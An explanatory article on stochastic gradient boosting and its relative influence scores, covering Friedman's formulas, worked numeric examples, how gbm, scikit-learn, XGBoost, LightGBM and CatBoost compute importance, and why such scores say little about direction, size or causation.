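# Relative influence scores in stochastic gradient boosting and their limits as explanations

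## What is stochastic gradient boosting, and why does it need summarising?

Stochastic gradient boosting is a statistical method for predicting an outcome from a table of past records. The outcome may be a quantity, such as the price of a house, or a yes or no, such as whether a student drops out of school. The method adds up many small decision trees, each of which corrects part of the error left by the earlier ones. It handles outliers, missing values and irrelevant variables well, and it usually predicts accurately without much tuning. But the model may contain thousands of trees, so analysts rarely try to read them and publish a summary instead. The standard summary is a table of relative influence, which gives each predictor (input variable) a percentage.

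Jerome Friedman, a statistician at Stanford University, developed stochastic gradient boosting in two papers. *Greedy Function Approximation* (2001) presented the general algorithm, and *Stochastic gradient boosting* (2002) added the random sampling that makes it "stochastic", though Friedman's preprint of the same title is dated March 26, 1999. Yoav Freund and Robert Schapire had already published AdaBoost, the first widely used version of boosting, in 1997.

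The method spread in large part because of gbm, a free package for the statistical language R. Greg Ridgeway wrote its first version in 1999. He reports in his course notes, *L8 Boosting and L1 regularization* (2025), that by March 2025 users had downloaded the current version almost 3 million times and researchers had used gbm in more than 2,000 scientific articles. Newer programs, chiefly xgboost and lightgbm, work on the same principle and can also run on graphics processors and large computer clusters.

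### Regression trees

A regression tree sorts records into groups and predicts one number for every record in a group. It starts with all the records in one group. A split divides a group in two by a condition on one predictor, such as family income above or below $25,000, and further splits may divide the resulting groups. The final groups are called leaves. For a new record, the tree predicts the leaf mean, which is the average outcome of the training records (those used to fit the model) in the same leaf.

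The software tries every possible dividing point on every predictor and keeps the split that lowers the squared error most. Ridgeway gives an example using 11,381 American students from the NELS survey, where the outcome is dropping out and the 14 predictors describe the student's family and school. These data allow 2,631 single splits, of which 2,554 are on one predictor, a numerical score for the family's socioeconomic status. The best split on that score is at −1.133. The overall dropout rate was a little under 5 percent. The rate was about 15 percentage points higher than that among students below the split, and 1.6 points lower among the others.

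A tree of this size is easy to read but coarse. Larger trees are finer but unstable, meaning that a small change in the records can produce a quite different tree. Boosting combines small trees by adding one at a time, without revising earlier ones. This avoids searching all possible small trees for the best combination, which would be impractical because the dropout data allow 6,922,161 trees with only two splits.

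### The algorithm

For an outcome that is a quantity, with squared error as the measure of fit, the steps are these:

1. Start from a constant, the average outcome, as the prediction for every record.
2. Subtract the current prediction from each actual outcome. The difference is the record's residual.
3. Draw a random part of the records, commonly half.
4. Fit a small regression tree to the residuals of those records.
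5. Multiply the tree's output by the learning rate, a small fraction such as 0.01, and add the result to the current prediction.
6. Go back to step 2, and repeat hundreds or thousands of times.

Each round is one boosting pass. In symbols, pass *m* turns the old prediction Fₘ₋₁(x) into

Fₘ(x) = Fₘ₋₁(x) + ν · hₘ(x),

where *x* stands for a record's predictor values, hₘ is the new tree and ν is the learning rate.

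The dropout example shows how slowly boosting learns. Ridgeway first runs the algorithm on the socioeconomic score alone, treating dropout as 0 or 1 and using a learning rate of 0.01. The first tree splits at −1.133, and the first pass raises the prediction for the poorer students by about 0.15 of a point rather than the full 15. The residuals hardly change, so the second tree is likely to split in much the same place. The model needs many passes to capture enough of this difference for other splits to improve the fit more. A strong predictor therefore appears in many of a boosted model's trees.

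The algorithm uses plain residuals when the measure of fit, or loss function, is squared error. For other loss functions, it replaces them with the negative gradient of the loss, which shows which way to change each record's prediction to reduce the loss, and how fast the loss would fall. With absolute error, the negative gradient is the sign of the residual, +1 or −1, so an extreme outcome affects the fit no more than an ordinary one. For a yes-or-no outcome with the usual likelihood-based loss, the negative gradient is the outcome (1 or 0) minus the current predicted probability. The trees then add up on the scale of log odds, the logarithm of p/(1 − p), and the software converts the total back into a probability. For both of these losses, the algorithm also resets the value in each leaf to the constant that reduces the loss most.

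Friedman derived gradient boosting from steepest descent, a standard way of minimising a function by repeated steps downhill. The method adjusts the predictions themselves, one for each training record. The gradient can be calculated only at the training records, so the method fits a tree that approximates it for any combination of predictor values, including those of new records.

### What the settings do

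The learning rate and the number of trees depend on each other, since smaller steps need more trees. Friedman measured the trade-off on 5,000 artificial records with ten predictors. The table gives the error as a fraction of the error from the best constant prediction.

| Learning rate | Trees at the best fit | Error |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 15 | 0.48 |
| 0.5 | 43 | 0.40 |
| 0.25 | 77 | 0.34 |
| 0.125 | 146 | 0.32 |
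| 0.06 | 326 | 0.32 |
| 0.03 | 855 | 0.32 |

Small steps cut the error by a third, though Friedman said he did not know why. Lowering the learning rate below 0.125 brings no further gain but requires more trees. Practitioners have nevertheless settled on very small steps. In the manual for gbm, *Generalized Boosted Models* (2024), Ridgeway recommends a rate as low as computing time allows, and usually aims for 3,000 to 10,000 trees at rates between 0.01 and 0.001.

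A model with too many trees begins to fit chance patterns in the training records. Analysts usually choose the number of trees by cross-validation, holding back each part of the records in turn and finding the number that gives the lowest error on the held-back parts. For the full dropout model, with all 14 predictors and a learning rate of 0.003, Ridgeway ran 3,000 trees and found the lowest error at 2,014, though any number from 1,500 to 3,000 would have worked. The notes report a slightly lower, and so better, loss for a model with ten times that rate (0.3911 against 0.3927), although they describe the faster model as clearly worse. The choice of rate seems to have mattered little on these data.

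Every tree gets the same learning rate, but the trees fitted first reduce the error more than those fitted later, as Elith, Leathwick and Hastie (2008) point out in an appendix to *A working guide to boosted regression trees*.

The size of a tree limits how many predictors it can combine. A tree with one split uses one predictor, so a sum of such trees is a sum of separate curves, one for each predictor. A tree with three splits can use up to three predictors, and it can express an interaction, where the effect of one predictor depends on the value of another. Friedman compared tree sizes on 100 randomly generated problems. Trees with one split, and so two leaves, had errors on average 23.2 percent above those of the best size for each problem, compared with 2.4 percent for six leaves and 3.7 percent for 21.

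Subsampling, the random draw in step 3, improves accuracy and saves time. On the same 100 problems, Friedman found that the best fraction to draw was about 40 percent with 500 records and about 60 percent with 5,000. The typical gains over using every record were 11 percent and 5 percent, respectively. The benefit was less dependable for yes-or-no outcomes. Friedman wrote that the reason for the improvement "is not clear" but suspected that subsampling reduces variance. Each tree would be less reliable, but the trees would resemble one another less, so their errors would cancel better in the sum. Two runs on the same records with different random draws will generally produce different trees, which matters for any summary of the model.

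### Why nobody can read the model

The dropout model has 2,014 trees with up to three splits each, so up to 6,042 splits use the same 14 predictors. With enough patience, someone could calculate one student's risk by hand. They would follow the student down each tree, multiply the sum of the 2,014 leaf values by 0.003, add the starting constant and convert the total to a probability. This would hardly explain the student's risk, because a given predictor appears in many of the trees, at different thresholds and alongside different predictors, and may raise the prediction in one tree and lower it in another.

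A model built from one-split trees can be summarised one predictor at a time. Ridgeway fitted 3,000 such trees to data on the same students, grouped the trees that split on the same predictor, and got ten curves that fit on a page. Trees with more splits cannot be grouped this way, because each leaf value belongs to a combination of conditions rather than to one predictor.

Bassan, Amir and colleagues (2025), in *What makes an Ensemble (Un) Interpretable?*, studied how hard it is to answer questions such as whether some of a record's values are enough to fix the prediction, whatever the other values are. A computer can answer this quickly for a single tree. For an ensemble (a model that combines many trees), the problem is coNP-complete, so the running time of every known method grows explosively in the worst case. Keeping the number of trees small makes the problem easier, but making each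 tree small does not. Boosting uses thousands of small trees, so it is one of the hard cases. These are worst-case results, and a particular model may be easier to explain.

Friedman warned that even a single tree needs to be interpreted with caution, because single trees are unstable. For boosted models, he proposed two summaries that "at least offer some insight". Relative influence is based on the error reduction from each predictor's splits. Partial dependence is the average prediction when the analyst sets one predictor to a chosen value in every record and leaves the others at their observed values.

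### The model, the world and one prediction

If a summary ranks socioeconomic status first in the dropout model, a reader may take this as a claim about the fitted model, about the causes of dropping out, or about why a certain student received a high risk score. Each of these claims needs different evidence.

A claim about the fitted model is only about its 2,014 trees. Someone who checks a model for errors or for compliance with the law wants this kind of explanation. In *Scientific Inference With Interpretable Machine Learning*, Freiesleben, Molnar and colleagues (2022) call this work model audit, and the auditor tests the model because they distrust it. They distinguish it from scientific inference, in which a researcher trusts the model enough to learn from it about the process that produced the data. According to them, even a very good model supports only conclusions about association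 unless the researcher adds assumptions about cause. *Learning from learning machines* (2021) describes the results of the usual explanation methods as "fundamentally about the model" and its internal mechanics.

Suppose that a model makes no split on family income because the socioeconomic score already carries the same information. Income is then irrelevant to the fitted model, but it may still be strongly associated with dropping out, and giving poor families more money might still keep some students in school. Raskutti, Sankaran and Ye (2026), in *Null importance*, define several senses in which a predictor can be irrelevant: the prediction never changes with it, the outcome is statistically independent of it, the best achievable accuracy is the same without it, or an intervention on it has no effect. A predictor can be irrelevant in one sense and not another, so a statement that income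 "does not matter" is incomplete unless it specifies the sense.

An explanation of one person's prediction has to start from that person's values. In the dropout data, risk is high at the lowest socioeconomic scores and levels off at higher ones, so a moderate change in the score could matter a great deal for one student and very little for another. The usual tool for explaining a single prediction is the Shapley contribution, which is a predictor's share of that prediction, averaged over the orders in which the predictors' values could be revealed to the model. *A Comparative Study of Methods for Estimating Conditional Shapley Values* (2023) describes it as explaining the model's behaviour for an individual observation rather than across all the data.

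Even for one student, an explanation of the model can differ from an explanation of the data. If the model ignores income, an explanation that follows the model gives income no credit, but one that follows the data may give it some, because a low income makes a low socioeconomic score more likely. *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (2020) argues that neither approach is right in general and that the choice should depend on the application.

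## How is relative influence computed?

To compute relative influence, a program credits the drop in squared error from each split to the predictor used in that split. It then adds up each predictor's credit across all the trees and expresses it as a percentage of the total for all predictors. This is how gbm does it, but Friedman's original formula also takes a square root, and several newer programs use a different measure by default.

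### The ideal measure

Friedman began with a definition of influence that does not depend on trees. If F(x) is the model's prediction for a record with predictor values x, the influence of predictor j is

Iⱼ = √( E[(∂F/∂xⱼ)²] · var(xⱼ) ).

The slope ∂F/∂xⱼ measures how fast the prediction changes as predictor j changes and the others stay fixed. The formula squares the slope so that a fall counts as much as a rise, and E averages the squared slope over all combinations of predictor values, weighted by how common they are. The variance, var(xⱼ), measures how spread out the values of predictor j are.

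A predictor gets a high score only if the prediction responds to it and its values differ among the records. Its units do not affect the score. If an analyst records income in thousands of dollars instead of dollars, the slope becomes a thousand times steeper and the spread a thousand times smaller, so the two changes cancel.

In a linear function, F = a₀ + a₁x₁ + … + aₙxₙ, the slope for predictor j is the coefficient aⱼ everywhere. If all the predictors have the same variance, their influences are proportional to the absolute values of their coefficients. For example, a predictor with a coefficient of −10 then has twice the influence of one with a coefficient of 5.

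The formula does not work for trees because a tree's prediction is constant within each leaf and jumps at the boundaries, so its slope is zero inside the leaves and undefined between them. Friedman took a substitute that behaves similarly from earlier work on single trees.

### From one split to the whole model

The substitute starts with the split improvement. For a split into a left and a right group, this is

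i² = wₗwᵣ / (wₗ + wᵣ) · (ȳₗ − ȳᵣ)².

Here ȳₗ and ȳᵣ are the two groups' averages of the values the tree is predicting, which are the residuals in boosting with squared error. The terms wₗ and wᵣ are the total weights of the records in each group, or the numbers of records if every record has a weight of 1. Before the split, the tree predicts one average for all the records being split. Afterwards, it predicts a separate average for each group, and the formula gives the exact amount by which this lowers the sum of squared errors.

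The improvement depends on the gap between the averages and on how evenly the split divides the records. Doubling the gap quadruples the improvement. With 100 records and a gap of 2, an even split gives an improvement of 25 × 4 = 100, but a split of 5 and 95 gives only 4.75 × 4 = 19. A condition that strongly affects a few people may therefore have low relative influence.

For a single tree T, Breiman, Friedman, Olshen and Stone had proposed in 1983 to add up the improvements from all the splits on the same predictor:

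Iⱼ²(T) = Σₜ iₜ² · 1(vₜ = j).

The sum runs over the splits t in the tree, and vₜ is the predictor in split t. The term 1(vₜ = j) equals 1 if that predictor is j and 0 otherwise, so splits on other predictors drop out. For a boosted model with M trees, Friedman took the average over the trees:

Iⱼ² = (1/M) Σₘ Iⱼ²(Tₘ).

Dividing by M scales every score by the same factor, so a program that sums the scores over the trees instead of averaging them produces the same percentages.

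Both formulas have a square on the left side because the improvement grows with the square of the gap, as the square of the ideal measure grows with the square of the slope. There is no proof that the sum of improvements approximates the ideal measure in general. Friedman wrote that the motivation was "based purely on heuristic arguments", and offered a test on a simple function as partial justification.

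### A worked example

Suppose there are four records and two predictors, A and B, each either 0 or 1. The outcome is y = 4A + 2B. The trees have one split each, the learning rate is 1, and every pass uses all four records.

| A | B | Outcome | Residual at the start | After pass one | After pass two |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | −3 | −1 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 2 | −1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 4 | 1 | −1 | 0 |
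| 1 | 1 | 6 | 3 | 1 | 0 |

The algorithm starts by predicting the average outcome, 3, for every record. A split on A would separate residuals that average −2 from residuals that average 2, for an improvement of (2 × 2 / 4) × 4² = 16. A split on B would separate averages of −1 and 1, for an improvement of (2 × 2 / 4) × 2² = 4. The first tree therefore splits on A. For the remaining residuals, a split on A would give an improvement of 0 and a split on B would still give 4, so the second tree splits on B, and the model then fits the data perfectly.

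The total improvement is 20, with 16 from A and 4 from B, so their shares are 80 and 20 percent. If the analyst takes square roots before scaling, the scores are 4 and 2, which scale to 67 and 33 percent. This matches the ratio of the coefficients.

The ideal measure gives the same answer. The outcome formula has a slope of 4 for A and 2 for B, and each predictor has a variance of ¼, so the squared influences are 4² × ¼ = 4 for A and 2² × ¼ = 1 for B. Multiplying these by the number of records gives 16 and 4.

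With a learning rate of 0.1, each tree that splits on A removes only a tenth of the gap that A leaves in the residuals. That gap starts at 4 and first falls below B's gap of 2 after seven trees, when it is 4 × 0.9⁷, or about 1.91. The first seven trees therefore all split on A, and if boosting stops there, B scores zero even though it affects the outcome in every record. The eighth tree splits on B, and later trees alternate between the two predictors.

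| Passes | Splits on A | Splits on B | A's share (%) | B's share (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 7 | 0 | 100 | 0 |
| 8 | 7 | 1 | 94.2 | 5.8 |
| 20 | 13 | 7 | 82.9 | 17.1 |
| 50 | 28 | 22 | 80.1 | 19.9 |

With enough passes, the shares return to 80 and 20 percent. A published model normally has hundreds or thousands of trees, so a predictor as strong as B is unlikely to score zero, but a much weaker one could if the analyst stops early. The shares also depend on tree size. A tree with three splits could split on A and then on B within each half, with improvements of 16, 2 and 2, which would give B its 20 percent in the first pass.

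After 50 passes, the credit adds up to about 105, although the squared error started at only 20. This happens because each split gets credit for its full improvement, while the model adds only a tenth of the tree's correction. At each pass, the squared error actually falls by 19 percent of the credit (1 − 0.9²). This proportion is the same for every tree, so it does not affect the percentages.

### Friedman's test on a linear function

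Friedman tested the formulas on a linear function of ten predictors, with coefficients −1, 2, −3 and so on up to 10. The predictors were uncorrelated and had the same variance, and the noise in the outcome was as large as the signal. He drew ten random samples, fitted a boosted model to each, took the square roots of the scores and rescaled them so that the largest was 100. If the formulas work, the rescaled scores should be close to 100, 90, 80 and so on down to 10.

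The table compares his averages with these ideal scores. The last two columns express the ideal scores as shares of 100 percent, with and without the square root.

| Size of coefficient | Average score | Standard deviation | Ideal score | Ideal share with root (%) | Ideal share without root (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100.0 | 0.0 | 100 | 18.2 | 26.0 |
| 9 | 90.3 | 4.3 | 90 | 16.4 | 21.0 |
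| 8 | 80.0 | 4.1 | 80 | 14.5 | 16.6 |
| 7 | 69.8 | 3.9 | 70 | 12.7 | 12.7 |
| 6 | 62.1 | 2.3 | 60 | 10.9 | 9.4 |
| 5 | 51.7 | 2.0 | 50 | 9.1 | 6.5 |
| 4 | 40.3 | 4.2 | 40 | 7.3 | 4.2 |
| 3 | 31.3 | 2.9 | 30 | 5.5 | 2.3 |
| 2 | 22.2 | 2.8 | 20 | 3.6 | 1.0 |
| 1 | 13.0 | 3.2 | 10 | 1.8 | 0.3 |

All the averages are within 3 points of the ideal, and the ranking was right in all ten samples. The weakest predictor had the largest error, averaging 13.0 instead of 10. The scores don't show the direction of an effect. The predictor with a coefficient of −9 scores about 90, as it would with a coefficient of 9.

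This is good evidence that the formulas work, but only in what Friedman called the simplest context. Every predictor affects the outcome, no two are correlated, and none changes the effect of another. The ideal scores are also 10 points apart, while the standard deviations are between 2 and 4.3 points. Predictors with closer coefficients could easily have swapped ranks from one sample to the next.

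### Square roots and scaling

Friedman's formula gives the square of a predictor's influence, so the last step is to take the square root. The gbm package omits this step. The code that Ridgeway documents in *Methods for estimating relative influence* sums the improvements recorded for each predictor's splits within each tree, then across trees. A predictor that never appears in a split gets zero. The usual summary function, which Ridgeway describes in *summary.gbm*, then scales the totals to add up to 100. The documentation attributes this method to Friedman's 2001 paper, but it is closer to the 1983 method of Breiman and colleagues, who used the sum itself as the measure of influence, not as its square. The successor package, gbm3, computes the same sum without a root, in code by Hickey and Ridgeway that is also titled *Methods for estimating relative influence*.

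For a model with a single outcome, taking the square root cannot change the order of the predictors, but it makes their shares more even. With coefficients from 1 to 10, the top predictor has an ideal share of 26 percent without the root and 18 percent with it. The five weakest predictors together have 14 percent without it and 27 percent with it. A reader of gbm's table, which omits the root, would probably conclude that a few predictors dominate the model, while a reader of a table that uses the root would probably conclude that influence in the same model is spread fairly widely.

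Without the square root, each percentage is a share of the total reduction in squared error, because improvements add up. Square roots don't add up to a meaningful total, but they are on the same scale as the effect, so a predictor with twice the coefficient gets twice the score. In the worked example, the scores of 80 and 20 percent are computed without the root, so they mean that A has twice the effect of B, not four times.

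Scaling is a separate choice from taking the square root. Friedman set the largest score to 100 and expressed the others relative to it. On this scale, A and B score 100 and 25 without the square root, or 100 and 50 with it. The optional scaling in gbm's lower-level function also divides by the largest score, so the top predictor scores 1. A published score of 25 could therefore mean a quarter of all the improvement or a quarter of the top predictor's improvement. If the table lists every predictor, the reader can usually tell which by adding up the column.

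The scores also depend on how many trees are used to compute them. By default, gbm's summary uses all the trees in the model, including any fitted beyond the best number. For the dropout model, the analyst has to enter 2,014 to get the scores for the trees that will make the predictions. If the analyst does not give the lower-level function a number, it picks the best one using a test set or cross-validation, and it uses every tree only if neither is available.

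### Outcomes with several classes

Some outcomes have more than two classes, such as a student who graduates on time, graduates late or drops out. Boosting then fits one tree per class in every pass, and each class k has its own series of trees, Tₖₘ. Friedman computed a separate score for each class:

Iⱼₖ² = (1/M) Σₘ Iⱼ²(Tₖₘ).

The square root, Iⱼₖ, shows how relevant predictor j is for separating class k from the other classes. Its average over the K classes is the overall score:

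Iⱼ = (1/K) Σₖ Iⱼₖ.

Friedman considered the separate scores useful in their own right, since different predictors often matter for different classes. An overall table hides this.

The gbm code pools the trees of all the classes and adds up their raw improvements. Friedman's method instead takes the square root of each class's squared influence and averages the results, which can produce a different ranking. Suppose there are three classes, and predictor P has a squared influence of 100 for one class and 0 for the others, while predictor Q has 25 for each. Friedman's method gives P an average of (10 + 0 + 0) / 3, or 3.3, and Q an average of 5, so Q ranks first. Pooling gives P a total of 100 and Q 75, so P ranks first. Pooling favours a predictor that is very good at identifying one class over one that is moderately useful for all of them.

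### Which records and which error

The program measures the improvement on the same training records it used to choose the split. No held-out records enter the calculation, so a split on a chance pattern adds to a variable's relative influence like any other split. By default, gbm draws a random half of the training records for each tree, according to its current manual, *Generalized Boosted Regression Models* (Ridgeway, 2026). Because of these random draws, the percentages differ slightly between runs, and an analyst who wants to reproduce a table exactly has to save the model or set the random seed.

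With squared error as the loss function, gbm's score for each predictor is exactly the reduction in squared error from that predictor's splits. With any other loss, according to Ridgeway, it is the reduction in squared error "in predicting the gradient on each iteration". In that case, the gradient takes the place of the residuals.

The result can be quite different from the drop in the loss. If the worked example instead uses y = 40A + 2B, the outcomes are 0, 2, 40 and 42. The loss is absolute error, the learning rate is 1, and the starting prediction is the median, 21. The negative gradient is the sign of the residual, which is −1 for the two records with A = 0 and +1 for the two with A = 1. A split on A predicts these signs perfectly, with an improvement of 4. The algorithm then sets each leaf to the median of its residuals, −20 or 20, so the new residuals are −1, 1, −1 and 1. A split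 on B predicts their signs perfectly, again with an improvement of 4.

A and B therefore score 50 percent each, although the first pass lowered the total absolute error from 80 to 4 and the second only from 4 to 0. A score from a model with absolute error is thus not a share of the reduction in absolute error. With squared error, A would have scored more than 99 percent. A small learning rate reduces the mismatch at first, since at 0.1 the first 29 passes all split on A. But signs do not shrink as residuals do, so a late pass that corrects tiny errors may add as much to a score as the first pass did. This example is extreme, and other loss functions behave more like squared error.

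### What the programs report by default

Two other programs, scikit-learn and H2O, compute relative influence much as gbm does. scikit-learn, a general machine-learning library for Python, stores its boosting scores in `feature_importances_`. The code for its *Gradient Boosted Regression Trees* averages the reduction in squared error over the trees and scales the scores to add up to 1, without taking a square root. For several classes, it pools the trees as gbm does. For losses other than squared error, its trees also predict the negative gradient, as scikit-learn's *GradientBoostingRegressor* explains. H2O, an open-source machine-learning platform, adds up the reduction in squared error over all the trees and displays the scores on a scale from 0 to 1, according to its guide *Variable Importance*.

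The scikit-learn code scales the scores only once, after combining the trees. If it scaled each tree's scores to the same total before averaging, every tree would count equally, however little it improved the fit. In the worked example with a learning rate of 1, one tree splits on A and the other on B, so the two predictors would get 50 percent each instead of 80 and 20.

Even programs that follow the same principle may give different results. In a post to the scikit-learn mailing list, *impurity criterion in gradient boosted regression trees*, Lyashevska (2017) reported that models from gbm and scikit-learn seemed fairly similar but had "rather distinct" importance plots. The programs' default settings also differ, with gbm fitting one-split trees to half of the records and scikit-learn fitting trees up to three levels deep to all of them.

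XGBoost and LightGBM are further from Friedman's measure. XGBoost's *Python API Reference* lists five measures for trees:

- `weight`, the number of splits on the predictor
- `gain`, the average improvement per split
- `total_gain`, the sum of the improvements
- `cover`, the average coverage per split, which reflects how many records the splits apply to
- `total_cover`, the sum of the coverage

The function `get_score` defaults to `weight`, which counts the splits on each predictor. It omits predictors with no splits, whereas gbm lists them with a score of zero. XGBoost's scikit-learn-style interface offers the same five measures through a setting.

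LightGBM's scikit-learn-style Python interface also counts splits by default. LightGBM's *Configure choice of `feature_importance_` in sklearn API* defines the alternative, `gain`, as the total over all splits, whereas in XGBoost the same word means the average. In R, LightGBM's *lgb.importance* returns the total gain, the cover and the number of splits, as percentages by default. XGBoost has a similar table in R, with columns that include cover and frequency.

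Ranking predictors by their average improvement per split can reverse the order given by their total improvement. Suppose that one predictor has a single split with an improvement of 10, and another has 100 splits with an average improvement of 5. The second predictor has the larger total, 500 compared with 10, but the first has the higher average. Counting splits instead gives a split that hardly improves the fit the same weight as one that improves it greatly.

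The table below shows how much the choice of measure matters in the worked example, for the model with a learning rate of 0.1 after 20 passes. Each measure is scaled to 100 percent.

| Measure | A (%) | B (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Total improvement | 83 | 17 |
| Average improvement per split | 72 | 28 |
| Square root of total improvement | 69 | 31 |
| Number of splits | 65 | 35 |

After 50 passes, A has 28 splits (56 percent) and B has 22 (44 percent). The later passes hardly change the predictions, but they keep bringing the counts closer to equal. The split count therefore depends heavily on how long the boosting runs, whereas the total improvement levels off.

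These figures use the plain squared-error improvement. The H2O guide *Variable Importance* points out that XGBoost's gain is more complicated, because it uses the second derivative of the loss as well as the gradient. So even an analyst who selects `total_gain` should not expect to match gbm's numbers exactly.

CatBoost, a boosting program from the Russian company Yandex, measures changes in the prediction instead of reductions in error. Its default for most models, which CatBoost's *Feature importance* calls PredictionValuesChange, compares pairs of leaves on opposite sides of a split on the predictor. For leaf values v₁ and v₂, with c₁ and c₂ records, each pair contributes

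(v₁ − avr)² · c₁ + (v₂ − avr)² · c₂,

where avr is the average of the two values, weighted by the numbers of records. The program adds up these terms over the trees and scales the scores to a total of 100.

CatBoost's formula equals c₁c₂ / (c₁ + c₂) · (v₁ − v₂)², which has the same form as the split improvement, but v₁ and v₂ are the values that the model adds to its prediction rather than averages of the residuals. In the worked example, these values equal the averages, so CatBoost's formula also gives 80 and 20 percent. They can differ when a program sets the leaf values in some other way, for instance by shrinking them towards zero. CatBoost may also combine several predictors into one, and it then divides the credit equally among them.

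For models that rank items, such as web pages in answer to a search, CatBoost uses a different default, LossFunctionChange. A predictor that describes the search itself has the same value for every page in the list. It may shift all the pages' predicted values a lot without changing their order much, so a measure based on changes in the prediction would overstate its importance. LossFunctionChange estimates how much worse the loss would be without the predictor. Retraining the model without each predictor would take too long, so CatBoost removes the predictor from the existing trees by averaging the leaves that differ only in which side of its splits they fall on. A negative score means that the loss is better without the predictor.

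| Program | Default score | Scale |
|---|---|---|
| gbm (`summary`) | Total improvement | Adds up to 100 |
| scikit-learn (`feature_importances_`) | Total improvement, averaged over trees | Adds up to 1 |
| H2O | Total improvement | From 0 to 1 |
| XGBoost in Python (`get_score`) | Number of splits | Count |
| LightGBM in Python (scikit-learn interface) | Number of splits | Count |
| LightGBM in R (`lgb.importance`) | Total gain, cover and number of splits | Percentages |
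| CatBoost, except for ranking | Change in the prediction | Adds up to 100 |

A table headed "feature importance" could contain any of these. To compare it with a table from another study, a reader needs to know the program, function and measure used, and whether the analyst took a square root.

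## What does a high percentage say about the model and the data?

A high percentage means that splits on that predictor accounted for much of the reduction in error on the training records. It does not show whether the predictor raises or lowers the outcome, how accurate the model is, or what would happen if someone changed the predictor's value.

### Three published results

Ridgeway computed the scores for the dropout model from its best 2,014 trees, each with up to three splits, at a learning rate of 0.003. He used the gbm3 package with the likelihood-based loss for a yes-or-no outcome. The program fitted each tree to a random half of the students, with at least ten students in every leaf. Survey weights made students from under-represented groups count more. The last column of the table shows which predictors also appear in his simpler model of 3,000 one-split trees.

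| Predictor | Share (%) | In the one-split model? |
|---|---|---|
| Socioeconomic status | 42.7 | Yes |
| Family structure | 11.8 | Yes |
| Family income | 8.8 | Yes |
| Family size | 6.4 | Yes |
| Parents' marital status | 6.3 | No |
| Region | 5.7 | Yes |
| Race | 5.1 | Yes |
| Pupils with free lunch at the school | 4.4 | Yes |
| Minority pupils at the school | 3.3 | Yes |
| Parental education | 2.7 | Yes |
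| Urban or rural location | 1.7 | No |
| Sex | 0.8 | No |
| Language at home | 0.3 | No |
| Type of school | 0.0 | Yes |

Socioeconomic status has a larger share than the next five predictors combined.

The first of two examples Friedman published in 2001 uses 13,317 garnets, a mineral found in rocks of the earth's mantle. The model predicts a garnet's titanium content from the concentrations of ten other chemicals and the tectonic setting where the rock was collected. Its trees have six leaves each, and its loss function limits the effect of extreme errors. Gallium and zirconium had by far the most influence, followed by manganese. Friedman got very similar results with other loss functions and tree sizes, as long as the models were about equally accurate.

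The second example uses 9,409 questionnaires from shopping mall customers in the San Francisco Bay Area. Friedman predicted income from 13 other answers, including age, education and occupation, and found that no small group of predictors dominated.

The shoppers' scores look more even than the students' partly because Friedman takes square roots and gbm3 does not. Taking square roots would lower socioeconomic status's share in the dropout model from 43 to 21 percent.

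### What analysts use the ranking for

A ranking helps an analyst decide what to examine next. The dropout model has 14 predictors and 91 pairs of predictors, which is too many to plot one by one. Friedman recommends starting with the most influential predictors, and he plotted the top three for the garnet data and the top six for the shopper data.

A ranking can also suggest which predictors to drop, but a score of zero applies only to the model that produced it. No split in the 2,014 trees uses the type of school, so deleting it from this model would not change any prediction. The one-split model does use the type of school, and it leaves out parents' marital status, which ranks fifth in the larger model.

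Ecologists who study where a species lives use the scores to describe both the model and the data. *Boosted regression trees for ecological modeling*, by Elith and Leathwick, gives an example using data from their 2008 guide with Hastie. The model predicts whether short-finned eels are present at a river site, and the data cover 1,000 sites, 202 of which had eels. In a model with 700 trees, summer temperature had 24.4 percent of the influence, native forest upstream 12.9, distance to the coast 11.9 and the survey method 10.6. The presence of a dam downstream had 0.09 percent.

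Elith and Leathwick then fitted a slower model, with 1,850 trees, and tested whether they could simplify it. Their program removes predictors one at a time and checks the error on held-back sites. The recommendation was to remove only the dam predictor. Maximum downstream slope was the fifth predictor removed in the test, although it had the fifth-highest score of 11 in the first model, at 8.2 percent. A low rank in one table is therefore only a rough guide to which predictors can be removed.

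The cross-validated deviance (a likelihood-based error, where lower is better) was 0.662 with the dam predictor and 0.692 after refitting without it. The difference is about the size of the standard errors, and the refit also used a larger random fraction of the records for each tree. Elith and Leathwick kept all 11 predictors because they consider weak predictors acceptable in a dataset of this size.

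### Direction, shape and size

The scores don't show whether a variable raises or lowers the prediction, as Friedman's linear test illustrates. *Opening the Black Box* (2025), which uses XGBoost to estimate Singapore's economic growth, notes the same limit for XGBoost's gain. The scores also don't show the shape of the relationship or its size in the outcome's units.

Partial dependence plots supply some of this. Each point is the average prediction with one predictor set to a chosen value. In symbols, the partial dependence on predictor *j* at the value *x* is

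f̄ⱼ(x) = (1/n) Σᵢ f(x, xᵢ,₋ⱼ),

where xᵢ,₋ⱼ stands for record *i*'s values on all the other predictors. Friedman also gave a shortcut for trees. At a split on another predictor, the program follows both branches and weights them by the fraction of training records that went each way, so it does not have to go through the data again.

Ridgeway reports these values for family structure. The last column converts the average log odds into a risk.

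| Family structure | Average log odds | Risk (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Father and female guardian | −2.86 | 5.4 |
| Father | −3.06 | 4.5 |
| Other | −3.15 | 4.1 |
| Mother and male guardian | −3.15 | 4.1 |
| Mother | −3.28 | 3.6 |
| Mother and father | −3.37 | 3.3 |

The model gives the highest risk to students living with a father and a female guardian, about two percentage points above the lowest-risk group. A reader could not work out either fact from a share of 11.8 percent.

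The vertical scale matters when reading these plots. Ridgeway first drew nine of them, each on its own scale, and all seemed to show striking highs and lows. On a common scale, the curve for socioeconomic status runs from roughly −4 to −0.5, and the others are nearly flat by comparison. The curve for the percentage of minority pupils runs only from −3.38 to −3.32, a difference in risk of about 0.2 percentage points.

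A variable's share of the total influence can be out of proportion to the range of its curve. Family structure has 3.6 times the influence of the percentage of minority pupils, but its curve covers more than eight times the range. One likely reason is that few students live with a father and a female guardian, and a split that affects few records adds little to a variable's influence. Another possibility is that the percentage of minority pupils raises the risk for some students and lowers it for others. Such effects cancel out in the average, but the splits still add to the variable's influence.

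For the shoppers, Friedman used one-split trees, so each plot shows a predictor's full contribution to the model. The plot for age shows income rising up to the group aged 45 to 54 and then falling, while the influence score shows only that age matters.

A plot of two predictors can reveal an interaction. For the garnets, when either gallium or zirconium is at its lowest, the other has very little effect on the predicted titanium. As one increases, the effect of the other grows. One-split trees cannot represent this interaction, and their error was 0.57 times that of the best constant prediction, compared with 0.43 times for six-leaf trees.

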